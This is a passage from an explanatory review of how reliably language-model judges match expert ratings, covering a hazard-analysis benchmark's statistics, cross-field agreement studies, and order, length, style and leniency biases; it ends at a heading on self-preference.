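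This version applies to whole populations, and a sample of $n$ documents has a slightly different limit:

$-1 \le \dfrac{3n\tau - 2(n+1)\rho}{n-2} \le 1$

(Xu and colleagues print $3(n+2)$ in place of $3n$, which must be a slip, because two identical rankings would then break the rule.) With 180 outputs, the middle term is 1.016. For a tau of 0.876, rho would have to be at least 0.815. Rounding to three decimal places can't explain the gap, so untied scores could not have produced this row.

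The actual scores must contain ties, since 180 outputs share five possible values. The several ways of handling ties can give very different results. Suppose a judge and an expert score 100 entries, using only 1 and 2. They agree on a 1 for 80 entries and on a 2 for 10. The judge scores five of the remaining entries higher than the expert does and five lower.

| Statistic | Treatment of ties | Value |
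|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, uncorrected | Counts tied pairs in the total, so they lower the result | 0.16 |
| Kendall's tau-b | Adjusts the total for ties in each rater's scores | 0.61 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | Leaves out every pair with a tie | 0.94 |
| Spearman's rho | Gives tied entries their average rank | 0.61 |

Gamma is so high here because it uses only 825 of the 4,950 pairs. Anyone who applies the formula $(C - D)/(C + D)$ to tied scores and leaves out the ties also gets gamma.

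Tau-b, the usual choice for tied scores, doesn't explain the SAFARI row. On a five-point scale, a tau-b of 0.876 requires a rho of at least about 0.845, even further from the reported 0.807. Gamma could explain the row, because it can be far above rho, and so could correcting tau for ties but not rho. The table may also contain a mistake. For instance, the two figures would satisfy the inequality if they were swapped.

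The problem is with the reporting and doesn't show that the judge graded hazard logic badly. If the reported tau is a correct tau-b, the true rho is higher than 0.807, which means stronger agreement. If the reported tau is actually gamma, the rho may be correct, but the tau can't be compared with tau-b figures from other studies. Wu and colleagues could resolve the problem by naming the versions of the coefficients they used and releasing the 180 pairs of scores.

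### When every system gets the same score

Nearly all the tested systems averaged about 0.2 on hazard logic and close to 1 on persons at risk. Scores this similar limit the judge's usefulness for comparing systems, even if it grades single outputs well.

If two systems average 0.18 and 0.22 on hazard logic, the gap between them equals 0.16 points on the original five-point scale. A slight preference for one system's writing style could reverse their order. Averaging over many outputs usually makes a ranking of systems more reliable, but it helps less when the scores are this close.

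The validation sample is also too small to check such a ranking. With 20 outputs per model and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval around a model's average would be about ±0.09, more than twice the gap between the two systems. The engineers' scores could confirm a large difference between systems, but not the order of systems that score nearly the same.

Correlation is also hard to interpret when most scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose the engineers and the judge both gave 170 outputs full marks for persons at risk and gave the other 10 the same lower score. The correlation would be perfect. If the judge then gave full marks to just two of those 10, it would fall to 0.89. Because a high correlation on such a dimension depends on very few outputs, researchers should report how many outputs received each score.

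The low average for hazard logic is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often produce plausible hazard narratives, which is difficult to square with an average near 0.2. One possibility is that the narratives sound plausible but leave out what matters. Another is that the judge deducts too much when a sound narrative differs from the reference. The correlation can't distinguish them, because it ignores any constant gap between the judge and the engineers. (The conversion matters here too. If the researchers had simply divided each score by 5, then 0.2 would be the lowest possible result.)

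The researchers could test this by asking engineers who have not seen the references to write entries from exactly the information the models received, then submitting those entries to the judge. If the engineers scored 0.8, the models' low scores would reflect a real weakness, but if the engineers also scored 0.2, the judge would mostly be measuring how closely a text resembles one expert's account.

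### The downhill road

Wu and colleagues inspected representative errors and found that models often identify the main malfunction but omit details of the scene, such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. One of their examples shows that it can be hard to decide whether an omission is a fault.

In the scenario, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h. That gap is more than the safe distance. The expert's entry describes the car producing unexpected drive force on a downhill urban road and hitting the vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's entry describes the car accelerating unexpectedly on a straight urban road and hitting the vehicle ahead. It omits the slope and the distance, which the expert's entry includes.

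The distance is the clearer omission, because the scenario states it and it affects how much time the driver has. At their original speeds, the two vehicles would meet in about six seconds from 33 metres apart, but in less than two seconds from 10 metres apart. The unwanted acceleration shortens both times. An engineer who read only "the vehicle ahead" could reasonably assume the shorter gap and rate the event as much harder to control.

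The slope is more debatable. The paper's summary of the scenario does not mention a hill. If the full case did, the model missed it. Otherwise, the expert added it from other knowledge, and a model could have matched the reference only by luck. The same uncertainty applies to "straight", which the summary does not mention either. "Straight" does not contradict "downhill", since a road can be both.

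Even if the model knew about the slope, the omission might not matter much. A 5% slope takes about 0.5 m/s² off a car's braking, which is a small loss on a dry road, where hard braking can exceed 7 m/s². On ice, the same loss could keep the car from stopping. The slope could also affect exposure, because cars spend less time on downhill urban roads than on urban roads in general.

The reference itself omits both speeds, although the difference between them helps determine how severe the collision would be. A candidate that stated the speeds and omitted the slope might be more useful to an engineer than the reference, but a judge that looked only for matches would give it no credit for the speeds.

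A fair rule would deduct marks for an omitted detail only if the model had access to it and changing it could change one of the risk ratings. Under that rule, omitting the 33 metres is a fault, but omitting the slope is a fault only if the case included it and it was steep enough, or the road slippery enough, to affect a rating. To apply the rule, the judge would need the full scenario as well as the reference, and perhaps a short list of the details the expert considered decisive.

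One could reasonably object to penalising even the missing distance, because HARA worksheets often record the operating situation in a separate column, and a reader who sees the whole row doesn't need the hazard description to repeat it. Wu and colleagues reply, in effect, that the missing information matters because road characteristics and vehicle spacing can change how the hazard develops and how engineers rate it. They are right if the description has to stand alone, but if it always appears beside the scenario, the better test is whether the model used the distance when it rated controllability.

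### Good descriptions and poor risk ratings

The second task doesn't depend on the judge, and its results are poor. Wu and colleagues compared the models with fixed rules that use only a few facts about each scenario. For example, the rules assign the highest severity class if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise base the class on the difference in speed.

The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They tested nine models in 18 set-ups.

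| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Fixed rules' macro-F1 | Set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The best ASIL score was only 0.261, from GPT-5.5. The reference labels have four levels: A, B, C and QM ("quality management", meaning that ordinary quality procedures are enough). A system that gave the same answer every time would therefore score below 0.25, and one that guessed evenly at random would average about 0.25 at most. On controllability, the rules beat most of the models even though they only ever assign C0 or C2, and so are wrong on every case that the experts rated C1 or C3.

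Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to be the main cause of the low score. Even if one label in ten were wrong, a good system could score far above 0.261. But macro-F1 penalizes rating a level C case as B as much as rating it QM, so some of the errors may be near misses on which two engineers could also disagree.

An error in one rating can change the ASIL. The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM. In another of the paper's examples, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h when a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts chose S3, E4 and C1, which add up to 8, or level B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which raised the total to 10, or level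 D.

Wu and colleagues attribute the error to the model focusing on how bad a collision would be and neglecting the distance available to avoid it. Ignoring reaction time and the unwanted drive force, the car could stop within 33 metres with gentle braking of less than 2 m/s². The scenario included this distance, but the model apparently failed to use it. This supports the decision to treat the missing 33 metres in the downhill example as a fault.

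Level D would have led to unnecessary work, but it would not have left the car underprotected. Ratings that are too low are more dangerous, and step-by-step reasoning made them more common. When the prompt asked for such reasoning, the share of level A, B and C cases rated QM across the models rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the benchmark, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A developer who relied on those ratings would have applied no special safety requirements to about two in five of the most serious cases.

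Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring and documenting hazards than to assessing risk on their own. Their doubts about risk assessment are well supported, but their more favorable view of hazard exploration and documentation depends more on the judge. The risk ratings can be used to test that view. If the hazard-logic score measures whether a description contains the facts that matter, models should rate controllability more accurately in the cases where their descriptions score well. If they don't, the score may depend too much on details that happen to be in the reference.

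## How closely judges match experts in medicine, law, science and business

SAFARI's correlations with engineers, 0.81 to 0.95, would be near the top of the results from medicine, where more than a hundred published studies use judges. Results in medicine and other fields vary widely, partly because the judges differ and partly because the experts do.

### Medicine

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies published up to February 2026. It compares correlations between judges and experts for 13 of them, and these ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Thirteen studies reported how often judges and experts agreed (66% to 96%, median 83%), and ten reported Cohen's kappa (0.59 to 0.88, median 0.78).

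The medians are only a rough guide to how a new judge will perform, because the task, the model and the experts differ between studies. They also depend on which figure is taken from each study. The highest correlation, 0.94, is for just one of five dimensions in a rubric for psychosocial safety. GPT-4o reached only 0.48 in a study of counselling replies that covered five subjective dimensions.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In one, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had deliberately altered. That drop is worrying for safety work because a reviewer of hazard analyses mainly needs to catch wrong entries.

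HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, provides another large set of expert labels. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes/no judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's reply met a criterion. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.709 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met").

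That standard was not high, because the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the items. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians answering at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Their 77.5% agreement gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.36.

Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but were not higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would reduce disagreement but not eliminate it.

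Other researchers have since tested newer graders on the same labels. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues. But Gemma gave the model gpt-oss-120b a total score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's score was 11.6 points higher on the hard subset of HealthBench and 6.4 points lower on the subset with criteria that physicians had agreed on. Two graders can therefore match physicians about equally well and still give the same model very different scores.

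The choice of cases can also change whether a judge appears to match the experts. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, checks graders on 52 of the English cases. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, below the 0.728 that the physicians scored against one another. On the Japanese cases, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Their scores for a whole case differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. A judge as reliable as these physicians could therefore still be too imprecise to grade a single case.

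Seniority may also matter. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared three judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about criteria. One group was mostly residents, who are still in training, and the other was mostly more senior attending physicians. All three judges agreed more with the residents' group. For GPT-5.1, macro-F1 was 0.779 with that group and 0.738 with the senior one. A company that validates a judge of hazard analyses against its junior engineers could likewise get a higher agreement score than it would with senior ones.

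*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is still often cited as evidence that judges fall short in expert fields. In the study, ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to 25 instructions in their own field. The language-model judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement within each profession also varied with the question asked, such as which answer was more accurate or more personal. These results are for models from 2024 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest.

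### Law

The most serious failure was by GPT-4o, which graded answers to a legal exam with the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis provided. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) submitted judgments written by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. Both the official examining committee and GPT-4o graded all three.

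In the table, the committee's points come first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
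| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

A candidate needed 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The committee failed all three works, while GPT-4o gave each at least 85. GPT-4o's scores were 51, 60 and 77 points higher than the committee's, with the largest gap on the worst work. GPT-4o and the committee nearly agreed on the language of the two better works, so most of the gap came from the legal substance.

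The committee gave the three works no points for legal provisions because they cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply. GPT-4o gave each work 28 out of 30. It probably did not compare the citations with the correct analysis one by one, since the works had different faults but received the same mark.

There were only three works, and the committee probably knew that models had written them, because the researchers livestreamed the session to staff of both institutions. Legal experts also disagree among themselves, as the Thai bar examiners did. But none of these factors plausibly explains the difference between 0 and 28 points, because some of the cited articles do not exist.

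The committee members found the texts convincing at first and discovered the faults only on a closer reading. GPT-4o may have missed the faults for the same reason. Karp and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable for this kind of grading without human checks. That was a fair conclusion for GPT-4o with one general prompt, but a current model would probably catch more of the errors. Extracting every citation and checking it separately against the statute would also help. The same procedure would suit a safety argument that relies on named safeguards, since a fluent argument can cite a safeguard that isn't in the design.

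### Science and business

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on much narrower decisions. Thirty-eight professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting each wrote tasks that they might give a junior colleague, along with 15 to 60 criteria for grading the resulting report. For example, one finance criterion is that the report states that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The professionals then checked reports by three models against the criteria, which gave 7,347 yes/no labels.

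Two more experts in the same field relabelled 1,127 of the items, and agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.912. That is surprisingly high, since experts applying yes/no criteria in PRBench reached only 0.589. One possible reason is that reviewers had already sent 41% of the criteria back for improvement. If the two experts could see the original labels, that would also have raised agreement.

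Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of more than 40 judge set-ups, with an overall macro-F1 of 0.792. It scored 0.873 in physics, 0.826 in consulting, 0.719 in finance and 0.702 in chemistry. Most of the other capable judges also did far better in physics than in chemistry. The tasks and their authors differed between fields, so these results don't show that chemistry is inherently harder to judge. But a judge with a good average can still be weak in one field, so one validated on braking systems may not work as well on battery chemistry.

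*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A human expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to write rubrics containing a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, each of which an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The judge received the paper, its rubric, one requirement and the ten most relevant files from the attempt.

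On attempts that human experts had graded, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83. Starace and colleagues call the model a reasonable stand-in for a human judge. That is plausible for measuring an agent's average progress, but less so for checking a single important requirement, because the judge would be wrong fairly often.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare models' finished work with that of a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time on the public set of 220 tasks, excluding 12 that it could not grade reliably. Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

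The five-point gap is larger than it sounds, because both figures are close to what a useless grader could score. GDPval counts a win for the model as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defines agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. A grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%, or 60% if the experts called a fifth of the comparisons ties. The automated grader's margin above 50% was about three-quarters of the experts' margin. Its agreement was also lower on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

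In the most recent comparison, *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score 72 ideas for AI research on six dimensions, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts did not know which system had produced each idea. Averaged over the dimensions, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using GPT-6 Astra as a judge.

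This is a good result, but it leaves room for improvement. By the reliability formula given earlier, if two equally reliable experts correlate at 0.57, a flawless judge would correlate with either of them at √0.57 ≈ 0.75, and with the average of three such experts at about 0.89. GPT-6 Astra is well short of both. The sample is also small, so a correlation of 0.59 on 72 items has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.72.

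GPT-6 Astra also generated all 72 ideas, and a correlation can't rule out that it graded its own work leniently. The result also doesn't show how well the judge would grade ideas written by people or other models.

Soundness, or whether the core argument holds, was the hardest dimension for the experts and for every judge to agree on. When agents developed the same ideas into detailed plans, judges' average soundness score for one set rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the importance score fell slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness scores mostly reflect how detailed the description is, which may help explain the difficulty in agreeing. Some of the increase could be deserved, because a plan that states its assumptions is easier to check. But a hazard analysis can be detailed and wrong, so a judge's soundness score needs particular scrutiny.

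### What goes with close agreement

The studies use different statistics, but those based on yes/no criteria can be put on roughly the same scale. If the judge and the experts mark the same share of criteria as met, then

$\kappa = 2 \times \text{macro-F1} - 1$

This conversion holds exactly for the physicians in *JHealthBench-L*, who had an F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512. It is only approximate for judges that are stricter or more lenient than the experts.

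| Labels and judge | Kappa, judge with experts | Kappa, experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, Gemma-4-31B (*MeditronFO*) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases, several graders (*JHealthBench-L*) | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Professional reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Wang and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The ProfBench judge agreed with its experts more closely than the medical judges did with theirs, but it fell much further short of the level at which its experts agreed with each other. High agreement among experts makes a high score possible for a judge, but doesn't make it likely. In a field where experts barely agree with each other, a judge can match their level of agreement, but that would be a poor reason to let it approve safety documents.

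Changing the experts' standard can still make a large difference. In the healthcare review, agreement dropped from 83% to 51% even though the judge's answers were the same in both calculations. A result that counts a match with any expert is therefore not comparable with one that requires a match with the majority.

The best evidence that stronger models agree more with experts comes from tests of several models on the same items. On the PaperBench items, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.59, GPT-4o 0.73 and o1 0.84, compared with 0.49 for random answers. On the InsightPro ideas, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.43 for the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra.

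But the gains can level off. On ProfBench, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.679, GPT-4.1 mini 0.764 and the full GPT-4.1 0.763. Raising reasoning effort from minimal to low improved the small GPT-5 nano from 0.632 to 0.754, but GPT-5 only from 0.770 to 0.781. Raising it from low to high added just 0.002 for GPT-5.

In medicine, more capable models sometimes agreed with physicians less than weaker models did. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 items that physicians had labelled. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the open model gpt-oss-120b did so 3.8 points less often. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 with a strict grading prompt had an average agreement of 0.759 with the two groups of physicians. The much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.777, and a judge trained for the task reached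 0.826.

A model that can understand the material apparently still has to learn how strict the experts are. A very strict judge may be preferable for a first safety review, but only if engineers have time to check its rejections for sound analyses. The developer should choose how strict the judge is deliberately, rather than find out after switching models.

Evidence that narrow criteria bring judges closer to experts is limited. In the healthcare review, judges agreed with experts 89% of the time when checking individual statements in hospital summaries and 73% of the time when grading mental-health counselling, but these figures come from separate studies with different judges and experts. In ProfBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly higher on criteria about finding information (0.813) than on criteria about reasoning (0.774). Of these sources, only the RAND study compared a broad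 criterion with the same criterion rewritten as several narrow ones, and its judges usually became less accurate. Narrow criteria probably help most when they describe facts that the experts also consider decisive.

The evidence about references has the same problem. SAFARI's judge did well with an expert reference, and GPT-4o did very badly even with the correct legal analysis, but the two tests differed in almost every other respect. Neither tested the same judge without a reference. The experiments described earlier did, and the benefit of a reference was clearest when the judge had a known answer to check. The Polish exam also shows that a judge may not use the reference it is given.

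Newer models have superseded nearly all the judges in these comparisons. GPT-4o, which graded the Polish exam, was also the most common judge in the healthcare review, used in 34 of its 134 studies. The HealthBench, ProfBench, PaperBench and GDPval graders date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra is the main exception, and its result covers only 72 ideas. The older figures probably understate how well a current judge can spot an invented citation or follow a technical argument. They are a better guide to how much experts disagree, because a new model does not change the labels physicians or engineers have already given.

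## Systematic biases of language-model judges

Unlike random error, bias is a judge's tendency to err in the same direction because of something other than quality, such as a document's length or its place in the prompt. Correlations with human ratings can hide bias, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns after finding that one of the four models it compared lacked the length bias of the other three.

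Researchers usually isolate a bias by changing one irrelevant feature and checking whether the verdict changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran many such tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also sent each original prompt twice, because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt is identical. If swapping the order of two answers changes 14% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the bias is 10 percentage points. They counted a bias only when it was clearly above 5 points. All their tests used pairs of answers to ordinary questions, so the biases may differ in size when judges grade hazard analyses.

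### Order of presentation

A pairwise judge has an order bias if it favours a document for coming first or second. Researchers can test for this by showing the judge the same pair in both orders. In Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

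The best current judges have almost no position bias. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, at most 6 in 100 verdicts changed beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for the two older judges.

Other recent results are much worse. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick one summary from each pair, with no option to call a tie. Judges chose the same position in both orders on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. These models are older, and the figures include choices that would have changed even if the comparison had been repeated in the same order. A judge that finds no difference between two summaries must still pick one, and their position may determine which.

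Position bias can run almost entirely in one direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs of summaries on which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. Across the two orders, the model chose the summary shown second both times for 794 pairs and the summary shown first both times for one pair.

How much position bias a judge appears to have also depends on the measure. *Reliability without Validity* measures how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. But this measure captures only the net preference for a position. A judge that chose whichever document came first on ten pairs and whichever came second on ten others would score zero, even though its verdict on all 20 pairs depended on the order.

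In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a machine-learning research design with a copy containing a planted flaw. They often chose the sound design when the two were presented in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that had a description of the flaw, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses. A judge may therefore be able to find a flaw but miss it because of the order of the documents, and a reviewer who runs the comparison only once can't tell that this has happened.

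The standard remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie or goes to an expert. This stops position from deciding the winner, but a judge that always chooses the second document will produce only ties. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues put that instruction in every prompt, but eight typed decision models still showed order bias. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Swapping the order changed up to 24% of their verdicts, a drawback for developers who might switch to them because the 2026 language-model judges typically cost 37 times as much.

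Pointwise judging does not avoid the problem entirely, because the judge still reads the possible scores and the criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy in which the judge grades each document several times, with the scores arranged so that each appears equally often in every position. For a five-point scale, this takes ten readings per document.

### Length

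Length bias is a judge's preference for a longer or shorter document when the content does not justify it. It is harder to isolate than order bias because a longer hazard analysis may identify more hazards or just use more words.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two with different kinds of pairs. In one kind, the longer answer is the shorter one plus filler. In the other, the shorter answer is a cut-down version that has lost real content. A good judge should not reward the filler but should prefer the complete version. All five judges did prefer the complete version, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00. Their reactions to filler were very different:

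| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (0 is neutral) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Newer judges seem to dislike padding more than older ones did. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 judges they tested were biased against the better answer when it contained padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Earlier tests could not detect this bias because they padded only the worse answer, so a judge that disliked padding looked accurate.

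It is debatable whether penalizing padding is a bias, since padding can make a text less clear and clarity is a legitimate criterion. But the same penalty could lower the score of a hazard analysis that repeats a hazard for each operating mode, as some formats require. A modern judge may therefore still have a length bias, even though it no longer rewards long answers.

Specific criteria appear to limit the effect of length on scores. Wang and colleagues varied the length of GPT-5's professional reports, which a judge checked against expert-written yes/no criteria. Reports that were 32% longer than the default scored 1.1 points higher out of 100, and those that were 31% shorter scored 3.0 points lower. Some of that difference must be deserved, since a shorter report has room for fewer of the required points.

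A developer can repeat both tests on real documents, such as a hazard analysis. Adding boilerplate to one copy should leave the judge's score about the same, and deleting a hazard from another should lower it.

### Confident and technical style

A judge has a style bias if its score depends on how a document sounds. Safety researchers worry that confident, technical prose will earn higher marks than the analysis deserves. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists as a known problem that judges reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. GPT-4o gave high marks to Polish legal judgments that cited non-existent provisions, which fits this pattern, but that comparison did not vary the style, so it can't show that style caused the high marks.

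Isolating a style bias requires two versions of a document with the same content, which are hard to produce because a rewrite may change the meaning or make the text harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and answers with an invented citation added. Both changes biased the 2026 judges no less than the 2024 judges.

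Surprisingly, judges tended to prefer the answer without the citation. For the typical typed decision model, adding a citation to the worse answer raised accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The ordinary judges were also biased when the citation was on the better answer. This preference may have been sensible, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. A test with real references to real standards would be more informative for engineering documents.

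Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some rewrites changed almost every ordinary judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the rewrites differed in more than tone. This bias is less relevant to hazard analyses, since few engineers would write one in a fearful tone. None of these tests measured the effect of confident engineering jargon, so the size of that effect in current judges is unknown.

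One remedy is to reduce the document to a plain list of claims before grading, which removes some of the original style. References to standards need a separate check. A judge's confidence does not reliably protect against these biases. In most tests, the typed decision models' confident verdicts rarely changed, but a change of tone or a citation on the better answer could overturn them. Authors who know what a judge rewards can also tailor their text to it, so a bias may be larger in practice than in a test.

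### Leniency

The average signed difference between a judge's scores and the experts' shows how lenient the judge is. For accept-or-reject decisions, a more useful measure is the false-positive rate, which is the share of bad documents that the judge approves.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, measured this rate for research proposals. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and kept the hypothesis and the planned experiments. They used reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound, then asked twelve models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

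On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones, so approval was weak evidence that a proposal was sound. When a stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong and well justified, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

A change such as moving the pass mark doesn't make a judge better at telling good proposals from bad. Suppose a judge has scored 100 sound and 100 unsound proposals, each out of 5, and only the pass mark changes.

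| Pass mark | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Raising the pass mark removes sound proposals along with unsound ones. All three rows use the same scores, so whatever the pass mark, a randomly chosen sound proposal scores higher than a randomly chosen unsound one 63% of the time (counting ties as half). Only a judge that scored the proposals differently could improve that figure.

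The real results look much like this on average, although individual models varied:

| Judge | Prompt | Sound approved | Unsound approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12 models | Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 |
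| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the three rows under the standard prompt but useless under the strict one, because it rejected everything. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt. It may have improved only because its original threshold was far too low, as with the move from 3 to 4 in the invented example, but the strict prompt could also have made it examine the proposals more carefully. Two data points per model are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

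Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are unsound. At the average rates, a judge given the standard prompt approves about 88 proposals, of which 15 are unsound, so the unsound share falls only from 20% to 17%. With the strict prompt, the judge approves about 33, of which 4 (12%) are still unsound, and rejects 51 of the 80 sound proposals.

The labels are questionable because the ICLR reviewers saw complete papers, and disappointing results may have lowered their scores for soundness. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals using the same information as the models. With these labels, the false-positive rate under the standard prompt was still 64.8%. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't show how often experts agree with each other, and some of the models' apparent errors may be on proposals where experts would disagree.

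The models could recognise serious faults. When the researchers gave 100 sound proposals experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models had more trouble with subtler faults, and access to the scientific literature did not solve this. At its strictest reported setting, a system that retrieved related papers still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals, compared with 73.3% of sound ones.

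Leniency that comes from the threshold is easy to correct. A developer can have experts grade a sample, then choose the prompt or pass mark that gives an acceptable balance of errors. Improving discrimination requires other changes, such as a more capable judge or a reference that supplies missing facts. The models tested in *SoundnessBench* are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. A low false-positive rate alone would not show that they do, because a judge that rejects everything also has a low false-positive rate.

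### Self-preference

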